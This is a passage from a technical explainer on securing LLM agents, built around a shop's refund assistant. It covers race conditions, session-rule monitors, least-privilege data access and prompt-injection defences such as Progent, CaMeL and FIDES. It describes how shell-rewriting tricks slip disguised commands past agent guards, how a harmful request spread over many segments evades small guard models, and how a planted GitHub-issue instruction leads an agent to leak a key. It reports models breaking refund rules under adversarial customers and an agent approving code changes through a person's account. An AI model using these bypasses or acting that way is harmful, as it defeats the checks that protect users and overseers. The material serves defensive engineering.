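Adding the other table to the condition wasn't enough either. In one test, an agent deleted a file record while another program was adding a reference to it. The database evaluated the condition against data from before the reference existed, so the deletion went wrong every time. Making both programs lock the same record first prevented the error and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the shop, the code that records bank reversals would have to lock the order too.

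When a write fails, the error message affects whether the model tries the unsafe action again. Zheng and colleagues found that models did so in 48.2% of cases when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. Giving the failed condition and its current value cut this to 1.6%. The database would block the repeated attempts anyway, so a good message mostly saves time. These figures come from four small open models, and larger ones may need less explanation.

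### When the application changes the data

A conditional write doesn't help if a later step changes the approved data, as when the shop's payment code converted an approved €1.50 into €1,500. In these cases, developers should canonicalise the data, then check it, then use it unchanged. If a step after the check alters the data, they should move that step before the check or repeat the check on its output.

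Developers may overlook steps they didn't write. Many coding agents run commands through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A guard first compares the command's text with a list of dangerous patterns. The shell then removes quotation marks, fills in variables and makes other changes to the text before running it, so the command that runs may differ from the one the guard checked.

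Ben Simon reported this weakness in June in *GuardFall* (2026), written for the security company Adversa AI. He and his colleagues found it in ten of the eleven popular open-source agents they tested, according to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*. An attack also requires the model to write the harmful command and the agent to run commands without asking or outside a sandbox.

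The exception was an agent called Continue, whose guard splits each command into parts and converts them to a standard form before checking them. It allowed none of Adversa's 21 disguised commands to run without the user's consent. The guard still has gaps, mainly with programs that are harmless or destructive depending on their options, because closing those gaps would require a list of every program's options. GitHub's Copilot also parses commands before deciding on permission. GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a lightweight parser that picks out command names, which aren't enough to detect a destructive option.

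Longer lists of forbidden patterns are a weak defence. Rashidi cites a study, ShellSieve, that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

A better repair is to avoid the shell by having the application start the program directly with a list of arguments, so that no shell rewrites them after the check. If the agent needs a shell, the guard can reject any command that contains variables or substitutions and have the model resubmit it with literal values.

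A file name inside the project folder may be a shortcut to a file elsewhere. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* recommends that reviewers check where such shortcuts lead before they approve a tool call. The application should then use the file found during the review rather than follow the shortcut again, since someone could redirect the shortcut after the review.

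The operating system's limits apply to the command that actually runs, regardless of how the guard interpreted it. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a command they approve can write anywhere their account can, and points them to the tool's sandbox for a firmer boundary. As a stopgap, Adversa suggests starting the agent with a different home folder so it can't find the user's keys and passwords in the usual place.

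### When the guard reads less than the model

Guard models are often small, and some can read only short texts. Llama Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, reads 512 tokens at a time, while GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000. If the application shortens a long message to fit the guard but sends the whole message to the main model, the guard never checks the rest. More often, the application splits the message into segments and blocks it if any segment scores above a threshold. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that this can miss a harmful request spread thinly over many segments, even though the main model can still piece the request together.

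The most reliable fix is to give the main model only text that the guard could read in one piece. This is a minor restriction for Ana's chat messages, since a complaint about a coffee machine rarely needs 512 tokens, but it would make an assistant for long contracts useless.

The guard can also combine its evidence across segments. Zhou and colleagues first ran 2,000 harmless long texts through a guard to learn which scores are normal, and set a background level of 0.1093. Their rule subtracts this level from each segment's score and adds up what remains wherever two or more neighbouring segments exceed it. In their example, three neighbouring segments scored 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157, all well below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The combined score is

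(0.3184 − 0.1093) + (0.3218 − 0.1093) + (0.3157 − 0.1093) = 0.628

so the guard blocks the message. Requiring neighbours avoids false alarms from a single odd paragraph.

Zhou and colleagues show only this one recovered attack, and they don't say how well the rule would work against an attacker who knows it. The rule might fail against an attack whose suspicious segments aren't next to each other. They also suggest that the application collect the most suspicious fragments from the whole text, join them and run the guard again on the result, which might handle such an attack better.

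### Masking, unmasking and judging

Unmasking reverses masking by putting the real data back in place of the placeholders. Both change text that a check may already have examined. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* shows how one software company orders these steps. On the way in, a keyword filter runs first, followed by masking and the customer's own checks. Two model-based judges then assess new tool results and the user's message before the main model runs. On the way out, the system masks or unmasks the response, runs the customer's checks again, then applies one judge to tool calls and another to ordinary answers.

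In Cloudera's order, the input judges read the same masked text as the main model. The output judges read the answer after unmasking, so they see any real card number before they allow the answer. Suppose the model writes "Your refund went to [CARD_1]". A judge that ran before unmasking would see a harmless placeholder and allow the sentence, and the next step would insert Ana's full card number.

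The drawback is that the output judge handles real personal data. If another company runs that judge, the shop sends that company the data that masking was meant to keep in-house, so the judge for unmasked text should run on the shop's own servers.

If the shop's own code decodes an attachment in the step after masking, the keyword filter has already run and doesn't check the decoded words. The later judges can still catch them, but a shop that relies on the filter has to run it again after decoding.

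The output judge skips tool calls, so only the tool-call judge and the customer's own checks cover them. Cloudera says the outbound masking step works on the response text, so a developer should test whether it also fills in placeholders inside a tool's arguments, and whether it does so before the tool-call judge runs. The shop also should not add its own step after the output judge. If it translates the approved answer into German, for example, Ana receives a translation that has not been checked.

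### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also change after it is approved. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server list and describe its tools. The model reads these descriptions, including any instructions planted in them. The shop might approve a parcel-tracking tool in March because its description is harmless, and the server could send a different description in May.

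Rashidi groups this with the outdated orders and web pages because in each case a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. The grouping is his own interpretation, but it suggests the same remedy: the shop can compare a tool with its approved version, as it does with an order.

With pinning, the shop stores a tool's name, description and list of arguments when it approves the tool, along with a hash of all three. Each time the agent connects to the server, the application computes the hash again. If the hash differs, it disables the tool until someone has reviewed the change. The application should put the text into a standard form before hashing, or a server that lists the same arguments in a different order would trigger a review. It gives the model the stored description, not the one the server has just sent, so that the model sees only the description that was approved.

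Pinning preserves whatever the reviewer approved, including a planted instruction that the reviewer missed. It also covers only the server's description of the tool, so the company that runs the parcel-tracking server can change the program without changing the description, and the shop's hash will still match. If the tool runs on the shop's own machines, the shop can also pin the program by installing one fixed version and verifying its hash. It can't do this with a remote server, so it has to keep checking what it sends to the tool and what comes back.

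## How can rules cover a whole session rather than one message?

Some of the shop's rules depend on what happened before a refund call, so even a call with current data and a valid approval record can break them. The shop may require customers to prove who they are before the assistant opens an order, forbid the assistant to email outsiders once it has read other customers' data, or cap refunds at €500 per customer per day. A check that receives only "refund, order 4502, €240" lacks the information to apply any of these rules.

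### What a single call leaves out

A check is stateless if it judges each message or call without a record of the earlier ones. Checks are often stateless because of where they run. Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, is AWS's managed service for building agents. According to Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, the function that carries out tool calls in this service receives the name and arguments of the current call but not the conversation history. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a GitHub issue, and an instruction planted in the issue leads the agent to call a tool that returns a secret key. The function behind that tool receives a well-formed call, with no sign that the user wanted only a summary.

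Datadog sells an alternative that checks the whole conversation at four points in the agent's loop. In the demonstration, it flagged the tool call for the key before the tool ran. This took six checks of about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each, or more than ten seconds in total.

Many rules need only a few facts about earlier steps in the conversation. The application records these facts as session state, outside the model's own text. A function that receives a single call can look them up in a database if it can identify the session. For the shop's three rules, the session state is the verified customer's name, whether the assistant has read other customers' data, and the amount already refunded. The dispatch layer updates these fields from the results of each tool it runs and reads them before it runs the next one.

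### One rule in three forms

One of the shop's rules lets the assistant refund an order only if the customer owns it and the login service verified the customer earlier in the same session.

The same rule can be written as a state machine, a list of the situations a session can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

| Current state | Event | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
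| Nobody verified | Refund call for any order | Block | Nobody verified |
| Nobody verified | Login service verifies Ana | | Ana verified |
| Ana verified | Refund call for Ana's order | Allow | Ana verified |
| Ana verified | Refund call for another customer's order | Block | Ana verified |
| Ana verified | Ana logs out | | Nobody verified |

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses it in one line:

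G ∀c ∀o ( refund(c, o) → ( ◆ verified(c) ∧ owns(c, o) ) )

- *c* stands for a customer and *o* for an order.
- refund(*c*, *o*) is true at a step where the assistant, acting for customer *c*, calls the refund tool for order *o*.
- verified(*c*) is true at a step where the login service confirms that the user is *c*.
- owns(*c*, *o*) is true if the shop's database lists *c* as the buyer of *o* at that step.
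- G means "at every step of the session", and ∀ means "for every".
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true", and ∧ means "and".
- ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one".

Before each refund, a program called a monitor adds the proposed call to the session's history and tests whether the formula still holds. The state machine lets the monitor store only the current state, so each check takes no longer in a long session than in a short one.

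The formula differs from the table after Ana logs out: the table blocks her refund, but ◆ verified(Ana) remains true because the login service verified her earlier. Even a monitor that enforced this formula correctly would pay a stranger who used Ana's computer after she logged out. Replacing ◆ verified(c) with (¬logout(c)) S verified(c) makes the formula match the table. Here ¬ means "not" and S means "since", so the expression requires a verification with no logout after it.

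### Two refunds at the same time

Suppose Ana returns two armchairs that cost €300 each. Marta has approved both refunds, and each approval record is valid for its own refund. Together they exceed the daily limit of €500. If two agents process them in parallel, both can pass the check on the limit:

| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Total on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads €0 refunded today | | €0 |
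| 2 | | Reads €0 refunded today | €0 |
| 3 | 0 + 300 is within 500, so it pays | | €0 |
| 4 | | 0 + 300 is within 500, so it pays | €0 |
| 5 | Writes 0 + 300 | | €300 |
| 6 | | Writes 0 + 300 | €300 |

The shop has paid €600 but has recorded only €300, so a later refund of €200 would also pass, bringing Ana's total to €800.

An atomic reservation prevents this. Before any money moves, the shop claims part of the limit with a conditional write, as it does for an order:

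```
update refund_limits
set    reserved = reserved + 300
where  customer = 'Ana' and day = today
  and  paid + reserved + 300 <= 500
```

The database makes one of the two updates wait for the other. Refund A changes the row and goes ahead. When the database evaluates the condition for refund B, it computes 0 + 300 + 300 = 600 and changes nothing, so the dispatch layer blocks the call. Once the payment for A succeeds, the shop moves €300 from "reserved" to "paid".

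A payment can also fail, or its outcome can remain unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do and consume, releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. A lost reply from the shop's payment provider can therefore temporarily use up Ana's limit, but can't let her exceed it. *Agent libOS* also separates reservations from a "preflight" check, which rejects requests that are plainly too large but sets nothing aside. If the shop used only a preflight check, both of Ana's refunds would pass.

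*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, compares several arrangements for three agents that spend from one budget at the same time. In one, the program checks the budget before each model call and records the cost afterwards, without a lock. Another reserves the estimated cost under a lock and returns the unused part. A third splits the budget among the agents in advance, which removes the race because they no longer share a balance. Splitting is simple, but it can block permitted work. If the shop split a €500 refund budget equally between two agents, neither could refund a €300 armchair.

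### Systems that enforce session rules

Researchers have built several monitors that sit between an agent and its tools. The table gives one main test for each of three systems.

| System and test | Unsafe or forbidden outcomes, without and with the system | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard; 0% | 59%; 54% | About 1 millisecond per check |
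| Agent-C, shop assistant using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% of adversarial runs broke a rule; 0% | 77%; 80% | 44% per task, measured on Qwen3-32B |
| ContrAgent, seven customer-service domains | 68% of forbidden tasks not properly blocked; 2% | 91%; 90% | 0.135 seconds on a 1.96-second task |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. The language has no operator for "earlier", but conditions are ordinary Python functions that can examine the agent's history, so a developer can write one that searches for an earlier verification.

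AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task in the robot test, such as pouring water on a laptop. In a test on risky code, they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The paper's claim of over 90% holds if you leave out two categories in which the agent wrote code without the intended fault (333 of 364, or 91%). People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set. The rules printed in the paper check the current action or situation, so the results are weak evidence about rules that depend on a session's history.

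*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system designed for rules that cover a whole session. Developers write the rules with operators such as "Before" and "After", and the rules can refer to the arguments and results of earlier calls and to the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules, the history and the call into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true, then checks whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open models it can do this while the model is still writing, but with commercial models it has to request a new call.

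The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail rules in 93% of ordinary tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, a customer insisted on a refund to an account other than the one used to pay, and the model attempted it although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, no run broke a rule.

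Agents also completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C, partly because a run that finishes the customer's task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, however, agents completed fewer tasks with Agent-C (35.8%) than with AgentSpec (38.7%). Agent-C also raised the average time for an ordinary task on that model from 333 to 480 seconds, including any extra steps the agent took.

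ContrAgent is much faster and uses state machines, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) derive from temporal-logic rules in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. They add counters for quantities such as the number of calls. They tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure either permits or forbids the customer's goal. Putting the procedure in the model's instructions raised safety from 32% to 94%, but the agent completed only 64% of permitted tasks. Using a second language model to judge every call gave 98% safety and 24% completion. ContrAgent reached 98% safety and 90% completion.

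The difference grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more constraints, an agent given the procedure in its instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while one with ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, the safety of written instructions fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98% because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's model.

These results probably make ContrAgent look somewhat better than it is. The researchers built their rules from the structured graph of constraints that SOPBench supplies for each procedure, whereas a real shop usually starts with a policy document in prose. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

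Blocking individual calls can't enforce every session rule. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after each refund. No single call breaks this rule, because the assistant could always send the email later. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the model of any required action it hasn't taken, and records a violation if the model still doesn't take it. The shop would do better to have ordinary code send the email whenever a refund succeeds.

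### Guarantees cover the written rule

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a session has followed the developer's rules so far, it will still follow them after any tool call that Agent-C allows. Neither this proof nor the 100% conformance in the tests shows that the rules prevent harm, because both concern only whether the rules are followed as written. The zero rate of harm adds little, since the researchers define harm as both breaking the policy and achieving a harmful goal. A system that never breaks the policy therefore scores zero by definition.

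In their main example, the rule lets the assistant open an order only after an earlier call has looked up a customer by email address and returned the order's owner. This follows τ-bench's policy, which accepts an email address as identification. Anyone who knew Ana's address could therefore read her orders without breaking the rule.

A violation can also be harmless. Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to recorded τ²-bench conversations and found violations in 97–99% of those where Claude 3.7 had reached the right result. The model had written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids but which is much less serious than refunding the wrong person.

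Language models can do only part of the work of writing the rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot, the rules missed about 29% of unsafe cases. Given an instruction not to pour liquids where that would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Kamath and colleagues had more success with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rules for the retail tasks gave the same scores as the rules the researchers had written. ContrAgent translates each generated formula back into English for a person to review. The reviewer should also test the rule on awkward cases such as the logout, because the English translation can have the same ambiguity as the original policy.

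### Keeping the session record correct

A monitor with perfect rules still gives wrong verdicts if its record is wrong. Some facts are hard to record because they depend on what a customer meant. *Concordat* (2026), another system that makes tools available only in certain states, gives the example of an airline customer who says, "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." A helpful model may treat this as consent to a particular change, which it isn't.

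Agent-C's tests included a tool that records the customer's confirmation in the session history. If the model calls that tool by mistake, the history contains a confirmation the customer never gave, which satisfies the rule. *Concordat* instead treats a human decision as a step that only a person can take, such as the click that creates an approval record.

Planted text can corrupt the record too. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to check recorded AgentDojo runs. One rule flagged bank transfers to anyone who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. Compared with flagging every financial action, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. A single planted line, formatted like an account entry, made the monitor accept 94% of the transfers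 it had flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting a recipient only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

A session rule that requires an event is useless if that event can't happen. Kekatos and colleagues also tried five general rules, such as requiring an approval before any payment. These flagged 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of harmless runs. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so nobody can approve anything and the approval rule flags every payment. In τ-bench, by contrast, customers gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of the recorded conversations. A shop that wants to require approval before payment must first build an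 approval step into the conversation.

The record also has to last for the right length of time. If the shop stores Ana's refund total with the chat session, she can reset it by opening a new chat. The shop should store the total with her customer account and the verification with her current login. The verification should also expire. In illustrative examples by Kekatos and colleagues, a rule with an eight-hour window allows an action six hours after authorisation and flags the same action after forty hours.

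When several agents work for the same customer, they may hold different copies of the record. The reception agent might tell the refund agent "Ana is verified". If Ana then logs out, the refund agent's copy is out of date. The shop should keep one record on its server and have the dispatch layer read it before every effect, whichever agent made the call. If the record is unavailable, the dispatch layer should block the call. Kamath and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proof for Agent-C, that no other process changes the tools' data while Agent-C is checking a call. A shop with parallel agents therefore still needs atomic reservations.

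Some risks can't be recorded in a field such as "verified" or "refunded". For example, a customer might extract confidential information through a series of innocent-looking questions. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses a trained model to give the whole conversation a risk score. It reports results on 1,200 test sessions, half of them harmless. When set to catch 90% of the harmful sessions, checks on single turns also flagged at least 67% of the harmless ones, while the session model flagged 0.8%. The test sessions come from the paper's own benchmark, so the error rate on real conversations could be much higher. The shop can use such a score to decide when to send a conversation to Marta, but it should still take the refund total from the database.

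## What does limiting data access add when a check is missed?

When Ana asked which card would receive her refund, the assistant wrote out the whole card number, and the output check finished too late to block it. The assistant only needs to tell Ana the last four digits, so the shop can prevent this without a faster check by having the database supply only those digits. Even if the check is late again, the assistant can't reveal the full number, because the database never supplied it.

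Limiting data access is least privilege applied to data, as in Evron's need-to-know advice. Limits on tools work the same way, so forged calls to the AgentCore harness could reach only the tools a customer had configured, according to AWS.

### A limit on the damage

Access limits don't help any check to detect an attack. They reduce what an undetected attack can do. If *p* is the probability that an attack gets past the checks, and *L* is the largest loss the application could then cause,

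expected loss per attack ≤ *p* × *L*

More accurate or better-timed checks lower *p*, the chance that an attack gets past them, while narrower data access lowers *L*, the loss if one does. Suppose a shop has 40,000 customers and its assistant can look up any order. One missed check could expose 40,000 addresses. If the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders, the same miss exposes one address. Once an attacker knows a way round the checks, *p* is 1 and the shop's loss depends only on *L*.

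The limit applies to each login, so a thief with ten stolen passwords can still read ten customers' orders.

### Ten documents, three of them forbidden

Many assistants answer questions using a company's documents. The application searches these documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Suppose the shop stores ten documents, and the application gives the model four of them. Ana asks why her refund is taking so long, and the search ranks the documents from 1 (most relevant) to 10. Ana isn't allowed to see document 1 (staff notes on suspected fraud), document 3 (another customer's complaint) or document 8 (a contract with a supplier).

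| Where the shop applies permissions | Documents the store returns | Documents the model reads | Forbidden documents the model reads if this step doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the search | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | None, if the database can't search without it |
| After retrieval | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| After the model writes the answer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 (it reads them in any case) |

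If the search enforces permissions, the store ranks only the seven documents Ana may see, and the model gets the best four. If the application filters after retrieval instead, it has to discard two of the four results, which leaves the model with only two unless the application fetches more. A fault can also cause the application to skip the filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the store has already released the forbidden text and only the filter keeps it from the model.

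Checking the finished answer is hardest because the model has already read the fraud notes, and the check must recognise their content in any wording. For example, "We are taking another look at your recent returns" reveals the suspicion without quoting the notes. The check's timing also becomes critical again, since the application may already be sending the forbidden information to Ana's screen.

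Checks that depend on meaning make many more errors than fixed rules. *ARBITER* (2025) uses language models to judge whether requests and answers suit a user's role, and reports 85% accuracy on artificial roles. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of the relevant cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

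The same survey describes a test of row-level security, in which the database applies a permission rule to every row it returns. Leakage between customers of a shared system fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a difference of about two queries, which is too few to prove much. A better reason to trust the method is that the database applies the rule to every search, including ones a developer adds later. If each search has to include its own permission condition, the developer of the shop's email assistant may forget it, just as the email code left out the refund check.

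A shop can also keep its fraud notes in a separate store that the customer assistant can't reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this as strong for the most sensitive material, but warns that copies and stores multiply as permissions get more complicated. Its worked example combines permission conditions in the search, a second filter after them and a separate store for restricted documents.

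*Privacy Conductor* (2026) places a gate between the assistant and the documents. The gate grants or denies access based on the user's role and relationship to the document, under a policy written by an accountable authority. It ignores the text of the request, so neither Ana's wording nor a planted instruction can obtain an exception.

All of these rules depend on correct labels. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels. If someone labels the fraud notes as public, the search will return them to Ana under a valid permission.

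### Old permissions and powerful accounts

To make searching fast, the shop builds an index in advance by splitting each document into passages and storing a copy of the document's permissions with each one. If Marta restricts document 4 on Tuesday, Monday's index still lists it as open to Ana. This check-to-use gap lasts until the shop updates the permissions stored with every passage of the document.

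The application can close most of the gap by looking up current permissions for the few documents the search returns, immediately before adding them to the model's input. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this kind of second permission check. In the example, the second check takes four lookups and removes document 4, but it can't add a document that Ana gained the right to read on Tuesday, because the search never returned it. That omission makes her answer worse but doesn't leak any data.

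The conversation history needs the same treatment. If the model read document 4 on Monday, it may still get the text from the history on Wednesday. The shop should store a reference to the document in the history and fetch the text again each turn, with a new permission check. The new check can't undo answers that already drew on the document.

Permissions also fail when the application requests data using the wrong account. Applications often log in to a database with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The shop's service account can read every order because the application serves every customer. If the assistant searches with that account, the database's row-level rules allow all ten documents. Computer scientists call a program that misuses its greater rights on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy".

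The application should instead pass Ana's identity, taken from her login, to the database, which should apply her access rights. The program that builds the index needs to read all ten documents, but it can use a separate account that the application never uses to answer customers' questions.

### Scoping tools and credentials

A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves to another system what its holder may do. The shop can limit an assistant's credentials by user, task and time. For a question about delivery, it could issue a token that allows the assistant only to read Ana's orders for the next 15 minutes. A planted instruction to open another customer's order then fails because the token covers only Ana, and an instruction to issue a refund fails because the token allows only reading. If someone finds the token in a log file the next day, it will have expired.

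Like the refund check, these limits belong next to the effect, in the system that holds the data or the money.

Agents that work on a user's files need limits on where they can write. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that run scientific computing jobs. These agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. The stated reason is that an agent could otherwise alter a startup file or its own settings, and so change its own permissions.

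An agent that uses a person's account can approve anything that person can. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial start-up that required someone other than the author to review each code change. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The agent should have had its own account, without permission to approve changes.

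Such limits seem to be rare in practice. The same paper cites an analysis of 10,008 software repositories in which fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared any permission boundaries. The paper treats this result as indicative only. Developers may set limits elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

An assistant can still do harm within its permitted scope. If it is allowed to refund order 4502, it might do so even though Ana has kept the machine. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant can send email, a planted instruction can still make it leak sensitive data in a plausible message. Limiting the assistant's tools doesn't prevent this, so the application also has to control which data may go into each call.

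### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a narrow set of permissions for each task. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

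A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. If Ana asks for a refund on the kettle in order 4417, the rules might be:

```
allow get_order   when order = 4417
allow refund      when order = 4417
```

When the agent has read the order and found that Ana paid €60, the model can propose adding "and amount <= 60" to the refund rule. A solver then searches for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. It finds none, so Progent applies the change automatically. Suppose a planted note in Ana's account later persuades the model to propose a rule for sending email. The solver finds a newly allowed call, and Progent asks for approval. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an automatic change must satisfy

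A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's prompt-injection tasks. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools.

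In both tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The results therefore measure GPT-4o's rule-writing more than the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad expansions. Attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5% when the first rules were left unchanged and zero when a careful person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read. The automatic version needs extra model calls to write the first rules, decide after each tool call whether they need changing, and write any new ones.

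*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested Progent with planted text that a program adapted to the defence being tested. The tests covered five models and three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The attack success rate with Progent stayed between 0.5% and 7.7%. The share of tasks the agents completed was 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points lower with Progent than without it, a moderate loss.

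Progent reduced task completion far more on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks designed mainly to test whether defences are practical. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without Progent and 6.7% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. Ma and colleagues observe that when a user lets the agent choose what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list", Progent often permits only tools that read. The rules then block actions the user wants as well as those the attacker wants.

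### CaMeL: a fixed plan with tracked data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that CaMeL uses two language models. One, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools or send instructions to the planner. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

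Suppose Ana uploads a letter from a repair shop and writes, "Email the details of order 4502 to the address in this letter." The plan might be:

```
details = get_order(4502)
address = extract(letter, "the repair shop's email address")
send_email(to = address, text = details)
```

A planted sentence in the letter can't add a refund, because the plan already exists and contains none, but it can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore records the sources and permitted readers of every value. The order details might come from the shop's database, with Ana and the shop's staff as permitted readers, while the address comes from the letter. Before the email is sent, a policy checks whether the recipient is permitted to read its text. It would block both a thief's address and the repair shop's, because neither is on the list, and Ana would have to approve the recipient herself.

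*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences in earlier AgentDojo tests, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". The retest by Ma and colleagues supports the security claim. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on any of the five models, and only in the travel tasks. Some travel attacks only steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left two of these out of their tests because no control on tool calls would catch them, and they may explain the few successes against CaMeL.

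CaMeL made agents much less useful. They completed 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 63% to 90% without it. GPT-5.4-mini did best with CaMeL, but its completion rate still dropped from 77.2% to 52.6%. Most of the models were small or fast, and stronger models might write better plans.

*SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, helps show where the loss comes from. With a fixed plan alone, its agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time. Adding controls on data flow cut attack success to zero, but also cut task completion to 29.0%. On this benchmark, the plan provided nearly all the protection. The data controls could matter more against an attacker who targets the data in a plan, as in the false address attack.

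CaMeL also takes more work to install than Progent, because developers have to rebuild the agent around the two models and the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove anything about a plan before running it.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the agent choose each step as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it.

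When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES is designed as if everything in a model's input could influence its output, so the output gets the combined label of all the input. For example, if Ana and Marta may read an order, and Marta and the warehouse may read a damage report, only Marta may read a summary of the two.

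Two policies use these labels. One allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The other allows a message only if all its recipients may read its contents. Costa and colleagues note that the second policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection but "bounds the *effect* of an attack". A misled assistant might still send a pointless email, but it couldn't send Ana's order to a stranger.

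Applied naively, the labels would paralyse an agent. One untrusted email in its input would make every later action untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps such text out of the main model's input and stores it in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the model needs to know something about the text, it can ask a second, isolated model. The design also lets the application restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls a letter can then influence whether the agent thinks it contains a refund request, but can't dictate anything further. (The AgentDojo test didn't use this restriction.)

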